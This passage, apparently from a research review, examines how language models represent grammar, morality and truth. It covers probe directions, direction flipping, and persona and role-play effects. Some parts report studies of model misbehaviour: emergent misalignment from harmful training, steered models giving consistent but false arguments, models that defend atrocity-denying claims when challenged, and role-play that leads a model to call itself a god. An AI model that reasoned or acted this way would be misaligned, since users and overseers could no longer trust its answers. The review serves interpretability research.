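| Gemma-2-9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

People's ratings of grammar and morality are almost uncorrelated, so squaring the correlations in the first two columns gives roughly the share of the variation that each accounts for. Grammar accounts for about 52% of the variation in Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings, and morality for about 20%.

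The price results look worse but are harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues compared the price ratings with retail prices rather than people's estimates, and people might also value a watch less after reading about a crime. A model may also be estimating the value of the whole event, and a kidney donation or a water project could reasonably be worth more than the watch.

### Rarity, size and newer models

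Models might rate both garbled sentences and terrible acts low just because both are rare in text. Cho and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is for a model. Perplexity correlated with the grammar ratings (−0.59) but only weakly with the moral ones (−0.15), so it could not easily explain the link between them. When they wrote new versions of the sentences with similar perplexity at every level of grammar, the correlation between the two ratings was still 0.40. They also report a correlation of 0.0491 after controlling for perplexity, but they describe it as high and significant, so the figure is probably a misprint for 0.491.

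Parameter count was almost uncorrelated with the strength of the effect (0.03), which counts against the idea that small models mix up grammar and morality because they have too few dimensions to keep them apart. Models trained on more text showed a weaker effect (a correlation of −0.71), but Cho and colleagues think this comes mostly from one family, Qwen3. Models from the same family tended to resemble each other, which suggests that something in how developers train them matters more than scale.

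Newer models have been less prone to the effect, with exceptions. An earlier version of the study, which Cho and colleagues presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, covered only grammar and morality and found the effect in some models. The revised version added Gemma 3, Qwen3, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-4.5 and three sizes of GPT-5.4. Moral content still affected grammar ratings in Gemma 3 27B but barely affected them in Qwen3-32B or GPT-5.4 nano. The newest of the added models date from March 2026, and there seem to be no results for models released since then.

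A model can rate grammar well and still mix different kinds of value. GPT-5.4 nano's price ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with morality. The model may be so good at grammar that little else affects its grammar ratings.

These findings rest on 17 acts, each written in four versions. The versions of an act are not independent, so the 68 sentences provide less evidence than 68 unrelated sentences would. Testing more models does not help, since any quirk in the choice of acts would affect every model. At least three of the sentences meant to contain one error are actually correct English, including "I sell counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients". This makes comparisons between error levels less clear, but does not affect comparisons that use people's ratings.

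### The overlap inside the models

Ratings capture only a model's answers, so Cho and colleagues looked for the overlap in the hidden states, using difference-of-means directions computed from other sentences. The moral direction came from 48 virtuous and 48 harmful acts, most of them dramatic, such as smuggling water into a war-torn city or detonating a nuclear device in an ocean trench. The grammar direction came from everyday contrasts such as "I go to the store" and "I goes to the store".

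They then scored the 68 test sentences along both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the two sets reached 0.75 at layer 21 of 28. As with the ratings, the moral scores varied with morality but not reliably with grammar, and the grammar scores varied with both. The statistics they report imply that morality accounted for about three times as much of the variation in the grammar scores as grammar did.

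The overlap is largest at layer 21, so looking only at that layer exaggerates it. At layer 19, grammar accounted for about one and a half times as much of the variation as morality. But the overlap extends beyond a few layers, and even at the last layer, morality accounted for slightly more of the variation than grammar.

In Gemma-2-9B, the grammar direction's scores on the test sentences did not vary reliably with the number of errors from layer 3 to layer 30 of 42, but they varied with morality at every one of these layers. Mistral-Small-24B showed the same pattern from layer 10 to layer 25. Cho and colleagues checked that the grammar direction gave correct and incorrect sentences different average scores in a separate set of pairs. A direction can pass that check and still fail on the test sentences, which cover subjects such as kidneys and counterfeit medicine. Wang and colleagues found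 a usable grammar signal in the base version of Gemma-2-9B with a fitted probe, so the problem is probably how Cho and colleagues built the direction, not the model.

The overlap appears in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B, so it doesn't come from training models to be helpful assistants. It also appears in embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. Learning to predict text is apparently enough to produce the overlap, though later training could strengthen or weaken it.

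### Flipping the moral direction

To find out whether the moral direction affects grammar ratings, Cho and colleagues changed it while the models were rating sentences. Ordinary ablation did not work reliably in their checks, so they subtracted twice the part of the hidden state x that lies along the direction d:

x′ = x − 2 (d · x / d · d) d

This reverses the sign of the moral information in the hidden state without changing the amount, so a kind act gets the score of a cruel one.

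Suppose, as an invented example, that a hidden state has two entries, one for grammar and one for morality. The moral direction is (0, 1), and the model rates grammar along (1, 0.2), which leans slightly towards morality.

| Sentence | Hidden state | Grammar score | After removing the moral direction | After flipping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, correct | (1, 5) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Kidney, garbled | (−1, 5) | 0 | −1 | −2 |
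| Medicine, correct | (1, −5) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Medicine, garbled | (−1, −5) | −2 | −1 | 0 |

At first, the garbled sentence about a kidney scores as well as the correct sentence about counterfeit medicine. Removing the moral direction corrects the scores completely. Flipping it reverses the error, so cruel acts raise the grammar score, and the scores follow grammar no better than before.

Flipping the moral direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B brought the model's grammar ratings closer to people's, although the effect varied from layer to layer. It also improved the model's price ratings, whose correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B showed similar improvements.

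A likely explanation is that only part of the moral information passes through this direction at any one layer. If half of its influence on the grammar rating comes by another route, reversing the half that passes through this direction brings the total influence to zero. This fits another of their results, in which flipping the moral direction lowered the correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68 on a separate set of scenarios. If the model had relied on that direction alone, the correlation should have become strongly negative.

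Cho and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call the conflation "repaired". The moral information may still be there, with two opposite influences that happen to balance. Flipping the direction more and less strongly could test this. If the improvement comes from cancelling, a stronger flip should eventually make the model prefer the grammar of sentences about cruel acts.

Flipping the grammar direction had the opposite effect and made the grammar ratings worse. Scores along the two directions are strongly correlated, but if both directions represented the same property, flipping either one should have changed the grammar ratings in the same way. Flipping the grammar direction is also the closest thing so far to a causal test of a general grammar direction, but the test is weak because the direction also carries so much moral information.

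The control tasks are of limited use because their questions have no moral content that could interfere with the ratings. Flipping the directions caused no consistent change in how models rated the size of animals, the temperature of American states or the wetness of weather. A more useful control would ask models how long each of the 68 sentences is, or how many people it mentions. If models also rated sentences about kind acts as longer, the problem would be with their use of rating scales rather than their idea of grammar.

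### Why grammar looked independent in other experiments

Li and Kim found that grammar directions have little to do with truth, plausibility or valence, yet grammar and morality scores have a correlation of 0.75. This apparent conflict arises partly because a correlation between scores depends on the sentences as well as on the directions. In the invented example, the grammar and moral directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.2, but the correlation between the scores is 0.71. The small overlap between the directions has a large effect because the acts differ much more in morality than the sentences do in grammar.

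The 17 acts range from giving a kidney to planning a massacre, so they would reveal even a small moral bias. Li and Kim's valence data would not, because they split 1,542 sentences that people had rated as grammatical at the average valence rating, which puts many nearly neutral sentences on both sides. They found that a few of their datasets about properties other than grammar overlapped with grammar, and they describe their directions as a mixture of grammaticality and general acceptability in which grammaticality dominates. Such a mixture could easily produce a large correlation on more extreme sentences.

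Most tests of grammar in models also hide this kind of interference. The two sentences in a minimal pair normally describe the same event, so moral content raises or lowers both scores together. In the example, the correct version scores two points higher than the garbled one for both the kidney and the medicine. Comparing the two versions of each sentence would not reveal the bias, but the model's ratings of sentences about different acts would still be biased.

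How the researchers built the directions probably explains much of the rest. Li and Kim usually fitted a probe on 1,600 sentences and Wang and colleagues on tens of thousands, whereas Cho and colleagues used 48 contrasts. With so few examples, accidental differences in content or wording affect the average more. A grammar direction fitted on thousands of varied errors might lean less towards morality and would almost certainly measure grammar better in Gemma-2-9B.

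The choice of models may also matter. Cho and colleagues report the overlap mainly in Qwen2.5, Gemma and Mistral models, none of which Li and Kim tested. Li and Kim did test Qwen3, and their grammar probes were especially successful in the largest Qwen3 model. Cho and colleagues found one of the weakest effects on grammar ratings in that same family. Instruction tuning can't explain the disagreement, since the overlap is present in base models too.

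Whether a model is answering a question also matters. Li and Kim gave the models plain sentences, but Cho and colleagues asked for a number from −10 to 10. General approval or disapproval could affect the rating when the model turns its judgment into a number. This cannot fully explain the overlap, because it also appears in the hidden states of base models, which have not been trained to answer such questions.

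Li and Kim subtracted the directions for other properties from their grammar direction, and it still detected errors. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction in a running model, the model's grammar ratings improved. The information about grammar remained in both studies, so moral content seems to interfere with a separate grammar signal rather than replace it.

The obvious experiment is to apply the better grammar probes to the 68 sentences, or to a larger set like them. Researchers could also adapt Li and Kim's test for string probability by fitting a probe to grammatical sentences about cruel acts and ungrammatical sentences about kind ones. If the probe still classified ordinary sentences correctly, the grammar signal would be largely free of moral content.

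### A shared axis for "good" and "true"

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that models make many different judgments along a single direction. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option," and took the first principal component of the hidden states at the last token. At layer 28 of 48, this direction explained 26.3% of the variance, and its scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choices.

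Steering along the same direction also changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative. It shifted the model's choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". Lu and colleagues named the direction the *valence–assent axis* because it seems to represent both how good something is and whether the model agrees with a claim.

To test how the shared axis relates to valence and truth, the researchers found separate directions for the valence of words and for the truth of statements such as "a comes before b". They then scored the same items along the shared axis and along each of these directions. Scores on the shared axis had a correlation of 0.964 with scores on the valence direction and 0.995 with scores on the truth direction.

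The directions could be far apart and still produce these figures. If true and false statements form two tight clusters, any two directions that separate the clusters will give almost perfectly correlated scores. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the shared axis differs from the direction for each task. The steering results are better evidence that the tasks have something in common.

Steering also changed the reasons the model gave. When Lu and colleagues steered it towards a wrong answer about alphabetical order, it wrote that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". In all eight instruction-tuned models they tested, stronger steering away from the truth produced these consistent but false arguments more often. In smaller models, the axis followed the model's own answers more closely than the correct ones. The "true" side of the axis is therefore better understood as agreement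 than as truth.

This helps explain why Li and Kim found little connection between grammar and truth. Their models were reading plain statements, while those of Lu and colleagues were about to output "right" or "wrong", or "support" or "oppose". A model may use the shared axis mainly when turning a judgment into an answer. If so, a model asked whether a sentence is grammatical would probably use the same axis, even if it had represented the errors along a different direction while reading. Lu and colleagues tested neither grammar nor base models, so nobody has checked this.

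### Whether a common signal causes the interference

A general signal for good and bad could explain why sentences about cruel acts get lower grammar ratings. A model rating grammar would have to place its answer on a scale from bad to good, and if the signal behind that answer also responded to the cruelty of the act, the rating would fall. The heads that Liga and colleagues found could supply such a signal, since they contribute to verdicts on cruelty, bad manners and lost raffles. Lu and colleagues found their axis in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, two of the models in which moral content affects grammar ratings.

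The one-way pattern is evidence against the simplest version of this account. If grammar and morality both affected the same signal, bad grammar should make the models rate an act as morally worse, but their moral ratings hardly depend on grammar. The account could still be right if a wrong verb form barely affects the signal while an attack on a crowd affects it strongly. That seems plausible, because people write with much more feeling about violent attacks than about grammar.

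The differences between models are harder to explain. Lu and colleagues found the valence–assent axis in all eight models they tested, but the effect of moral content on grammar ratings is strong in some models and almost absent in others. The effect also depends on what a model is rating. Moral content affects Gemma 3 27B's ratings of grammar much more than its ratings of prices, while the reverse is true of GPT-5.4 nano. A common signal may make interference possible, but something else must determine how much it affects a particular answer. Perhaps a model falls back on general approval when it has no clear answer. This would fit the newest models, whose grammar ratings are accurate and little influenced by morality, but nobody has tested it.

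It is also unclear whether morality or valence interferes with the grammar judgments, because nearly all the good acts in the 68 sentences are admirable and nearly all the bad ones are upsetting. Adding correct and garbled sentences about floods and lottery wins would separate the two. If models gave "I lost my house in a flood" a low rating for grammar, wrongdoing would not be needed to explain the effect. That outcome is more likely, given how the heads that Liga and colleagues studied responded to luck.

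Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from language itself, because people use "good" for deeds, meals and sentences alike. They connect it with *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. They think the bad behaviour may spread because the model already represents different kinds of badness close together. If so, models that mix grammar and morality more strongly before such training should be more prone to emergent misalignment after it, which researchers could test. Cho and colleagues plan to study the connection but have no results yet.

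## Whose judgment the representation records

A swindler writes in a diary, "I sold fake heart pills to forty pensioners today." A moral probe's score for this sentence could record any of three judgments.

Each predicts something different when the context changes and the sentence stays the same:

- **Common opinion.** The score ignores who is speaking. It is equally low in a boastful diary and in a remorseful confession.
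- **The speaker's judgment.** The score moves with the speaker. It is high in the diary and low in the confession.
- **The model's default.** The score moves only when the model's conduct does. It stays low for as long as the model would condemn the sale and refuse to help with it, whoever is speaking.

Researchers can test whether a representation records common opinion or the speaker's judgment by using a speaker with unusual opinions. It is harder to distinguish the speaker's judgment from the model's default, because a language model produces text by predicting what some speaker would write.

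### Why the speaker and the model are hard to separate

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a base model to an author who has to understand the characters in a story. In their example, Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. A model can only continue the story well if it represents what David wants. One can write the idea as

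P(w | t) = Σ P(w | a, t) · P(a | t), summed over all possible authors a

Here t is the text so far, w is a continuation, P(a | t) is the probability that author a wrote the text, and P(w | a, t) is the probability that this author would continue with w. Suppose the diary makes it 90% likely that the author is an unrepentant swindler and 10% likely that the author is someone remorseful. The swindler would boast next 80% of the time, and the remorseful author would do so 10% of the time. The probability of a boast is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

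That number describes both the author's likely behaviour and the model's own output. A base model's task is to continue text as its author would, so it has no separate behaviour to compare with the author's. Any probe that tracks what the author finds acceptable will therefore also track the model's policy.

An older experiment suggests how a model might come to represent the people who wrote its training text. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained a small model from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so combining 3 and 2 might correctly give 5 or incorrectly give 1. In one version of the data, two authors used the true meanings at least 80% of the time and two others at most 20% of the time. A linear probe could then predict whether the model was about to give a true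 answer, even for operators the probe had not seen. The prediction was harder when each author was truthful about different operators and no group of authors was truthful in general.

The model seems to have learned a general signal for truth by grouping authors who tend to be right. It might learn a signal for moral wrongness in the same way, by distinguishing decent writers from cruel ones, but the experiment included no moral content.

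Instruction tuning does not remove the difficulty. According to Marks and colleagues, it mainly refines one character, the Assistant. A prompt such as "Respond as a swindler" replaces that character with another, which changes the speaker and therefore what the model does. If a probe's score then changes, the probe could equally well be recording the speaker's judgment or the model's default. The change can still be evidence that the probe is not recording common opinion, which stays the same whatever the prompt.

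### Liberal and conservative personas

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) fitted moral probes to a model with no persona. They then applied the same probes after telling the model to "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". Their main model was the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

They fitted the probes using pairs of first-person actions that few people would argue about, such as lying to a supervisor about being sick and truthfully reporting an illness. They built three kinds of probe: one used the whole hidden state, one used eight features from a sparse autoencoder, and one used the model's representations of hand-picked words such as "ethical" and "wicked", to guard against learning incidental patterns in the fitting sentences. On 400 new actions, all three were about 99% accurate without a persona and remained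 highly accurate under both personas.

The researchers then used 300 actions on 30 disputed topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labor unions. They expected liberals to endorse half of the actions and conservatives the other half. With the same probes, the median probability of "acceptable" for the conservative half was 3 to 21% under the liberal persona and 67 to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe.

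Common opinion explains the probe's stable readings for ordinary actions, such as lying to a supervisor, because liberals and conservatives agree about them. It does not explain the readings for actions they disagree about. The probe might record the common opinion of whichever group the prompt selects, but then its score would no longer be independent of the speaker.

The speaker's judgment predicts both results if "speaker" means the character who is about to reply. Kozlowski and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token before the model replies. The person who reports the action is the same under both personas, and only the character who is about to reply changes, so the score follows that character's judgment. This experiment does not test whether the score would also follow the judgment of the person who has just spoken, such as the boastful swindler.

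The personas changed the model's answers as well as the probe readings, and the two are also consistent when the model has no persona. Llama then tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones, and the probes rated nearly all the liberal actions acceptable. The researchers also applied a matching set of truth probes to claims about subjects such as election fraud and climate change. Even under the conservative persona, these probes rated many conservative claims untrue, and the model rarely denied the reality of climate change. The probes thus seem to record the opinions of the conservative the model actually plays, who is more moderate on such points than some real conservatives.

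Kozlowski and colleagues found similar shifts in seven other instruction-tuned models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The personas were almost the same in the early layers, and a clear difference appeared about 40 to 50% of the way through the network. One weakness is that the labels for which side would endorse each statement came from GPT-5 mini rather than a survey.

The personas also changed which words the model associates with "good". Kozlowski and colleagues placed 9,493 common words on an axis from conservative to liberal and on another from bad to good. Without a persona, the two positions were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Liberal words tended to fall closer to "good" under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75), as conservative words did under the conservative persona (0.79). This affected the model's answers too. When the researchers steered the model along one axis, its ratings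 on other axes shifted in ways that matched the geometry of the current persona better than the geometry of the opposite persona.

So the conservative persona may raise the score of anything that sounds conservative, without the model judging the particular action. This is the valence problem again. One could test for it with descriptions that use conservative vocabulary for acts conservatives condemn, such as stealing from the church collection plate. If the conservative persona raised the score for that theft, the probe would be responding to the vocabulary.

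### Opposite day

Kozlowski and colleagues set the persona with a single instruction, but a conversation can also draw a model into a role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers in turn as the model's reply, and read the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". A linear probe gave each answer a score for how factual it was. They summarised the results as

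margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)], summed over all questions

If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the two scores are swapped, it adds −3. A negative total means the probe now ranks the false answers as more factual.

The researchers began with a prompt based on a children's game, in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two examples. The margin for factual questions turned negative, as did the margin for a second probe fitted on questions about ethics. Both margins also turned negative in Qwen3 14B.

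The game is informative because it changes what people say without changing what they think. A child who answers "yes" to "Is it all right to steal?" on opposite day still thinks that stealing is wrong. If the ethics probe recorded common opinion or the speaker's sincere judgment, its score should stay the same. But the model's answers do change. On general factual questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 99% to 11.8%. The probe therefore seems to track which answer is the right one to give, as Lampinen and colleagues suspect. Reading the hidden state at the answer probably makes this more likely, since what matters there is whether the answer fits the conversation.

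### Role-play and stories

To get a better factuality probe, Lampinen and colleagues refitted it on questions from inside and outside the game, so that it had to be accurate on both. They did not refit the ethics probe this way, so the rest of their evidence concerns facts.

The improved probe still flipped during longer conversations. In one, a published exchange, the topic was whether an AI is conscious. In another, the AI explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The researchers replayed both scripts as if Gemma had written the AI's lines. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the topic of the conversation became negative. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the conversation about consciousness. In a script where two AIs argue about whether they are conscious, the readings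 swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was.

Stories had much less effect. When the user asked for a story and the model wrote one about a civilisation living inside the sun, the readings hardly changed. A story about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the role-play did.

This contrast rules out the simplest explanation, that a model comes to represent a claim as true after reading it often enough, because the stories were full of false claims too. Writing the claims is not enough either, since the model wrote them in both cases. But when a story ends, the ordinary assistant answers the next question, whereas a model that has been playing a god is still playing one when the question comes. What the model represents as true seems to depend on the role it is playing when it answers.

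It does not separate that role from the model's policy, because Gemma's answers changed along with the readings. Over the conversation, Gemma's accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness. A better test would apply the probe to a line in the story where a character says that people live in the sun. If the probe classified that line as true while the model still answered correctly outside the story, the probe would be tracking the character's beliefs. The same design would work for morality, with a villain's opinions in place of claims about the sun.

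The evidence from stories is also limited, since there were only two. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

### Characters with outdated beliefs

Another study of personas, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), found that the model's representation of truth hardly changed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black had models play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each character, they collected false statements that the character would have believed and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One that Darwin would have believed is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", a theory that physicists have since abandoned.

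With a detailed prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time. The prompt lowered the truth probe's scores for all kinds of statement, but by less for the character's false beliefs (0.91 on average at one layer) than for other falsehoods (1.88). The character's opinions therefore affected the scores, and this effect appeared for all 15 characters at the main layer, but it was far too small to make the probe score the false beliefs as true.

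Sturgeon and colleagues also changed the models by training. They rescaled the truth scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They then had the model assert a false claim, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often it stood by the claim. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift of false statements towards "true" | Claims defended when challenged |
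|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training, which teaches a character's worldview in more depth | 0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The shift of 0.12 is relative to falsehoods that the character would have rejected. The last row involves no historical character, and its shift of 0.28 is for false statements that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible for them.

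The light training is the most useful case here because the candidate judgments differ. The model answers as Darwin and repeats his mistakes, yet the probe still rates them as false. Its score therefore matches the modern consensus rather than the speaker's judgment or the model's immediate output. The score also fits the model's behavior when challenged, since it usually retracted the claim, often without leaving the role. The model was more likely to defend individual statements with higher truth scores. The rate rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for those one above. "The model's conduct" can therefore mean its first answer or the position it keeps when challenged, and the two may support different readings.

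A model may also record more than one judgment at a time. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a second probe to separate the falsehoods a character such as Darwin would endorse from those he would reject. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003). They take this as evidence that "Darwin would agree" and "this is true" are separate properties inside the model. That may be right, but the endorsed statements are mostly superseded theories and the rejected ones are often made up, so a probe could separate them without any information about Darwin.

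### Why the studies of personas disagree

The kind of statement explains part of the difference. Kozlowski and colleagues found large shifts for disputed claims, while ordinary facts stayed as stable as in the case of Darwin and the aether. But it cannot explain all of the difference, because Gemma's readings flipped on fairly settled questions about chakras.

Where the researchers read the hidden state probably matters more. Lampinen and colleagues read it at the answer, and Kozlowski and colleagues just before the reply. When Kozlowski and colleagues averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt, the differences between the two personas' geometries shrank by about half. Sturgeon and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the statement, when the model may not yet have prepared a reply. They report that moving the statement into the model's own turn made no significant difference,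 so the model's closeness to giving a verdict may matter rather than whose turn it is. This would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that, in models about to answer, a valence–assent axis followed the model's agreement more closely than it followed the truth.

If so, a probe at the end of a sentence could detect something close to common opinion, while a probe just before the reply could detect the judgment of the character about to reply. The same model could represent both during the same conversation.

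The experiments with historical characters tested facts, and nobody seems to have repeated them with moral judgments. Doing so would be useful because political personas disagree only about questions that are still open. An Athenian chronicler would see nothing wrong with "I bought two slaves at the market", which almost everyone now condemns. If the sentence still scored low under that persona, the moral direction would reflect the modern consensus. If the score rose, the direction would reflect the character's judgment even where modern opinion is settled.

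### The present speaker and the other party

Persona prompts change the character who is about to reply, but a conversation has at least two parties, and they may disagree. To test whether a model represents their attitudes separately, researchers have to vary each party's attitude independently. The best example is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and chose each party's emotion at random, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. It then computed separate directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each party's emotion, both during that party's own turns and during the other's.

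The direction for the human's emotion while the human speaks was very similar to the one for the assistant's emotion while the assistant speaks. Both were nearly perpendicular to the directions for the emotion of whoever was *not* speaking. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore has one set of emotion directions for the current speaker and another for the other party, and neither set is specific to the assistant.

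Even the directions for the current emotion do not always match what the speaker expresses. In one test, the user writes, "I feel really great right now", and reports taking the painkiller Tylenol. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the score for "terrified" rose in the later layers, most sharply just before the assistant's reply. The user is cheerful, so the score must reflect either an assessment of the situation or the reply the model is preparing. A moral probe might likewise give the swindler's diary a low score that reflects the coming reply rather than the diarist's own judgment.

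Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of a character's emotion, readable even when the emotion had no bearing on the current sentence. Their probe did well on new examples of the same kind, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The model may look up a character's emotion when the emotion is relevant instead of holding it in every hidden state. If moral attitudes work the same way, a probe may find no record of the assistant's view while the model is processing someone else's sentence.

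The experiment would need to be repeated with moral attitudes, because approval is not an emotion. The first speaker would approve of an act, such as keeping a lost wallet, in half of the dialogues and condemn it in the other half. The second speaker's attitude would vary independently. The results could then show which speaker's attitude an existing moral probe tracks. If it tracked neither, common opinion or the model's default judgment would better explain its output.

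To tell those two apart, one could compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Marks and colleagues made a similar comparison using outputs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user would flip a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The message stopped at "it came up". The model continued with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the result that led to a task it preferred, while the base model gave each side of the coin a probability of about 50%.

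The speaker in this experiment is the user, and moral opinions don't affect how a coin lands. The assistant's preferences must therefore have influenced what the model wrote as the user. This is the clearest sign so far of a default that does not depend on the speaker, although it appears in the model's output and not in a probe.

Marks and colleagues offer several explanations and do not choose between them. The network as a whole may have acquired the assistant's preferences. It may have learned to expect stories in which events go the way the assistant would like. Or the assistant's traits may carry over into every character the model writes. On the last view, the model's default judgment is that of the character it has practised most, and differs from a speaker's judgment only in being harder to switch off. One could look for the same effect in hidden states by having the base and instruction-tuned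 versions of a model read the swindler's diary. If the base model's moral scores followed the diarist and the tuned model's scores were lower, instruction tuning would have added a separate judgment to the model's reading of other people's text.

### Dialects and learners' errors

The same question arises for grammar, because English has more than one set of rules. Speakers of African American English use several negatives in one clause where standard English allows one. *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (2023) pairs the example "I ain't taking no bus to come meet you" with the standard version "I'm not taking a bus to come meet you". A grammar probe might score the first sentence as an error wherever it occurs, or only in text by someone who otherwise writes standard English.

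There seems to be no published test of whether a grammar direction adapts to the rules of a dialect. The English probes of Wang and colleagues and Li and Kim were built from standard written English. The probes' partial success on other languages, such as Swedish, suggests that a grammar direction can adapt to the text. But a dialect may be harder for a model to identify than Swedish, because it shares most of its words with the standard language and many people treat its rules as mistakes.

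A test would need three versions of a sentence:

- "I'm not taking a bus" follows the rules of standard English.
- "I ain't taking no bus" follows those of African American English.
- "I ain't no taking bus" follows neither.

Each sentence would follow a paragraph by the same writer, in standard English for half the trials and in African American English for the other half. If the direction records the grammar of standard English, the dialect sentence should score low after both paragraphs. If it records the writer's own grammar, the dialect sentence should score high after the dialect paragraph, while the scrambled sentence should still score low. The scrambled sentence is an essential control because both scores would rise if the probe scored every sentence higher after informal text.

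String probability is the main confound. A paragraph containing "ain't" makes another "ain't" more likely, which alone might raise the score. Li and Kim's control for string probability would work here too. The researchers would also need ratings from speakers of the dialect. *DialectGen* (2025) uses a suitable questionnaire, which asks people whether a sentence follows the rules of their own variety of English. Asking raters only which dialect they speak would be a rough guide, since more of the raters in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* used double negation than spoke African American English.

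Dialects also offer a way to test whether the direction reflects the writer's usage or the model's. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models default to standard English and often make grammatical mistakes when they attempt the dialect. A researcher could therefore have a model read a message in African American English and reply in standard English. If the message scored as well as its standard version, the direction would reflect the writer's usage, because the model would still be using standard English.

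Learners' errors would make a different test, because what learners write conflicts with the rules they are trying to follow. Someone who writes "Yesterday I goes to the store" is usually not following another set of rules, and would accept the correction. If the score for "I goes" rose after a page of similar errors, the direction would be recording what this writer tends to produce. If the score stayed low, it would be recording the rules the writer is trying to follow.

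The learner seems more likely than the dialect speaker to get a low score. If models track grammaticality because errors cluster in careless or inexpert text, the signal is useful only as long as the model still registers each new error as an error. The moral counterpart of the learner is a thief who knows that stealing is wrong. A probe would rate another theft as acceptable if it tracked the thief's habits, but not if it tracked the thief's moral beliefs.

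## Whether the representation matches what the model itself does

A language model's hidden states can represent something as unacceptable even when the model produces it, much as a thief can know that stealing is wrong and still steal. This mismatch is easiest to measure for grammar, because a base model's behaviour there can be expressed as a number that anyone with access to the model can compute.

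### What a model would write

A base model writes one token at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it has just computed. Its chance of writing a whole sentence is the product of these probabilities:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a sentence's string probability is, by definition, the likelihood that the model generates that sentence. For a base model, string probability is therefore the model's policy.

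Wang and colleagues' probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the same models' string probabilities did. A probe can therefore use the hidden states to make a distinction that the model's own output does not follow. Suppose people write "are" instead of "is" after "The key to the cabinets" one time in twenty. A perfect base model would write "are" equally often, but a good grammar probe could still classify every one of those sentences as an error.

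Hu and colleagues argue that an accurate model of text has to allow for people's mistakes, so this gap is not a malfunction. A more direct test would be to let a base model write freely, collect its mistakes and check whether the probe detects them. If the probe did, the model would be making errors that its hidden states distinguish from correct usage.

Wang and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models because tuning changes word probabilities in ways that depend on the task and on how developers want the assistant to behave. For example, an assistant may give even a well-formed insult a very low probability.

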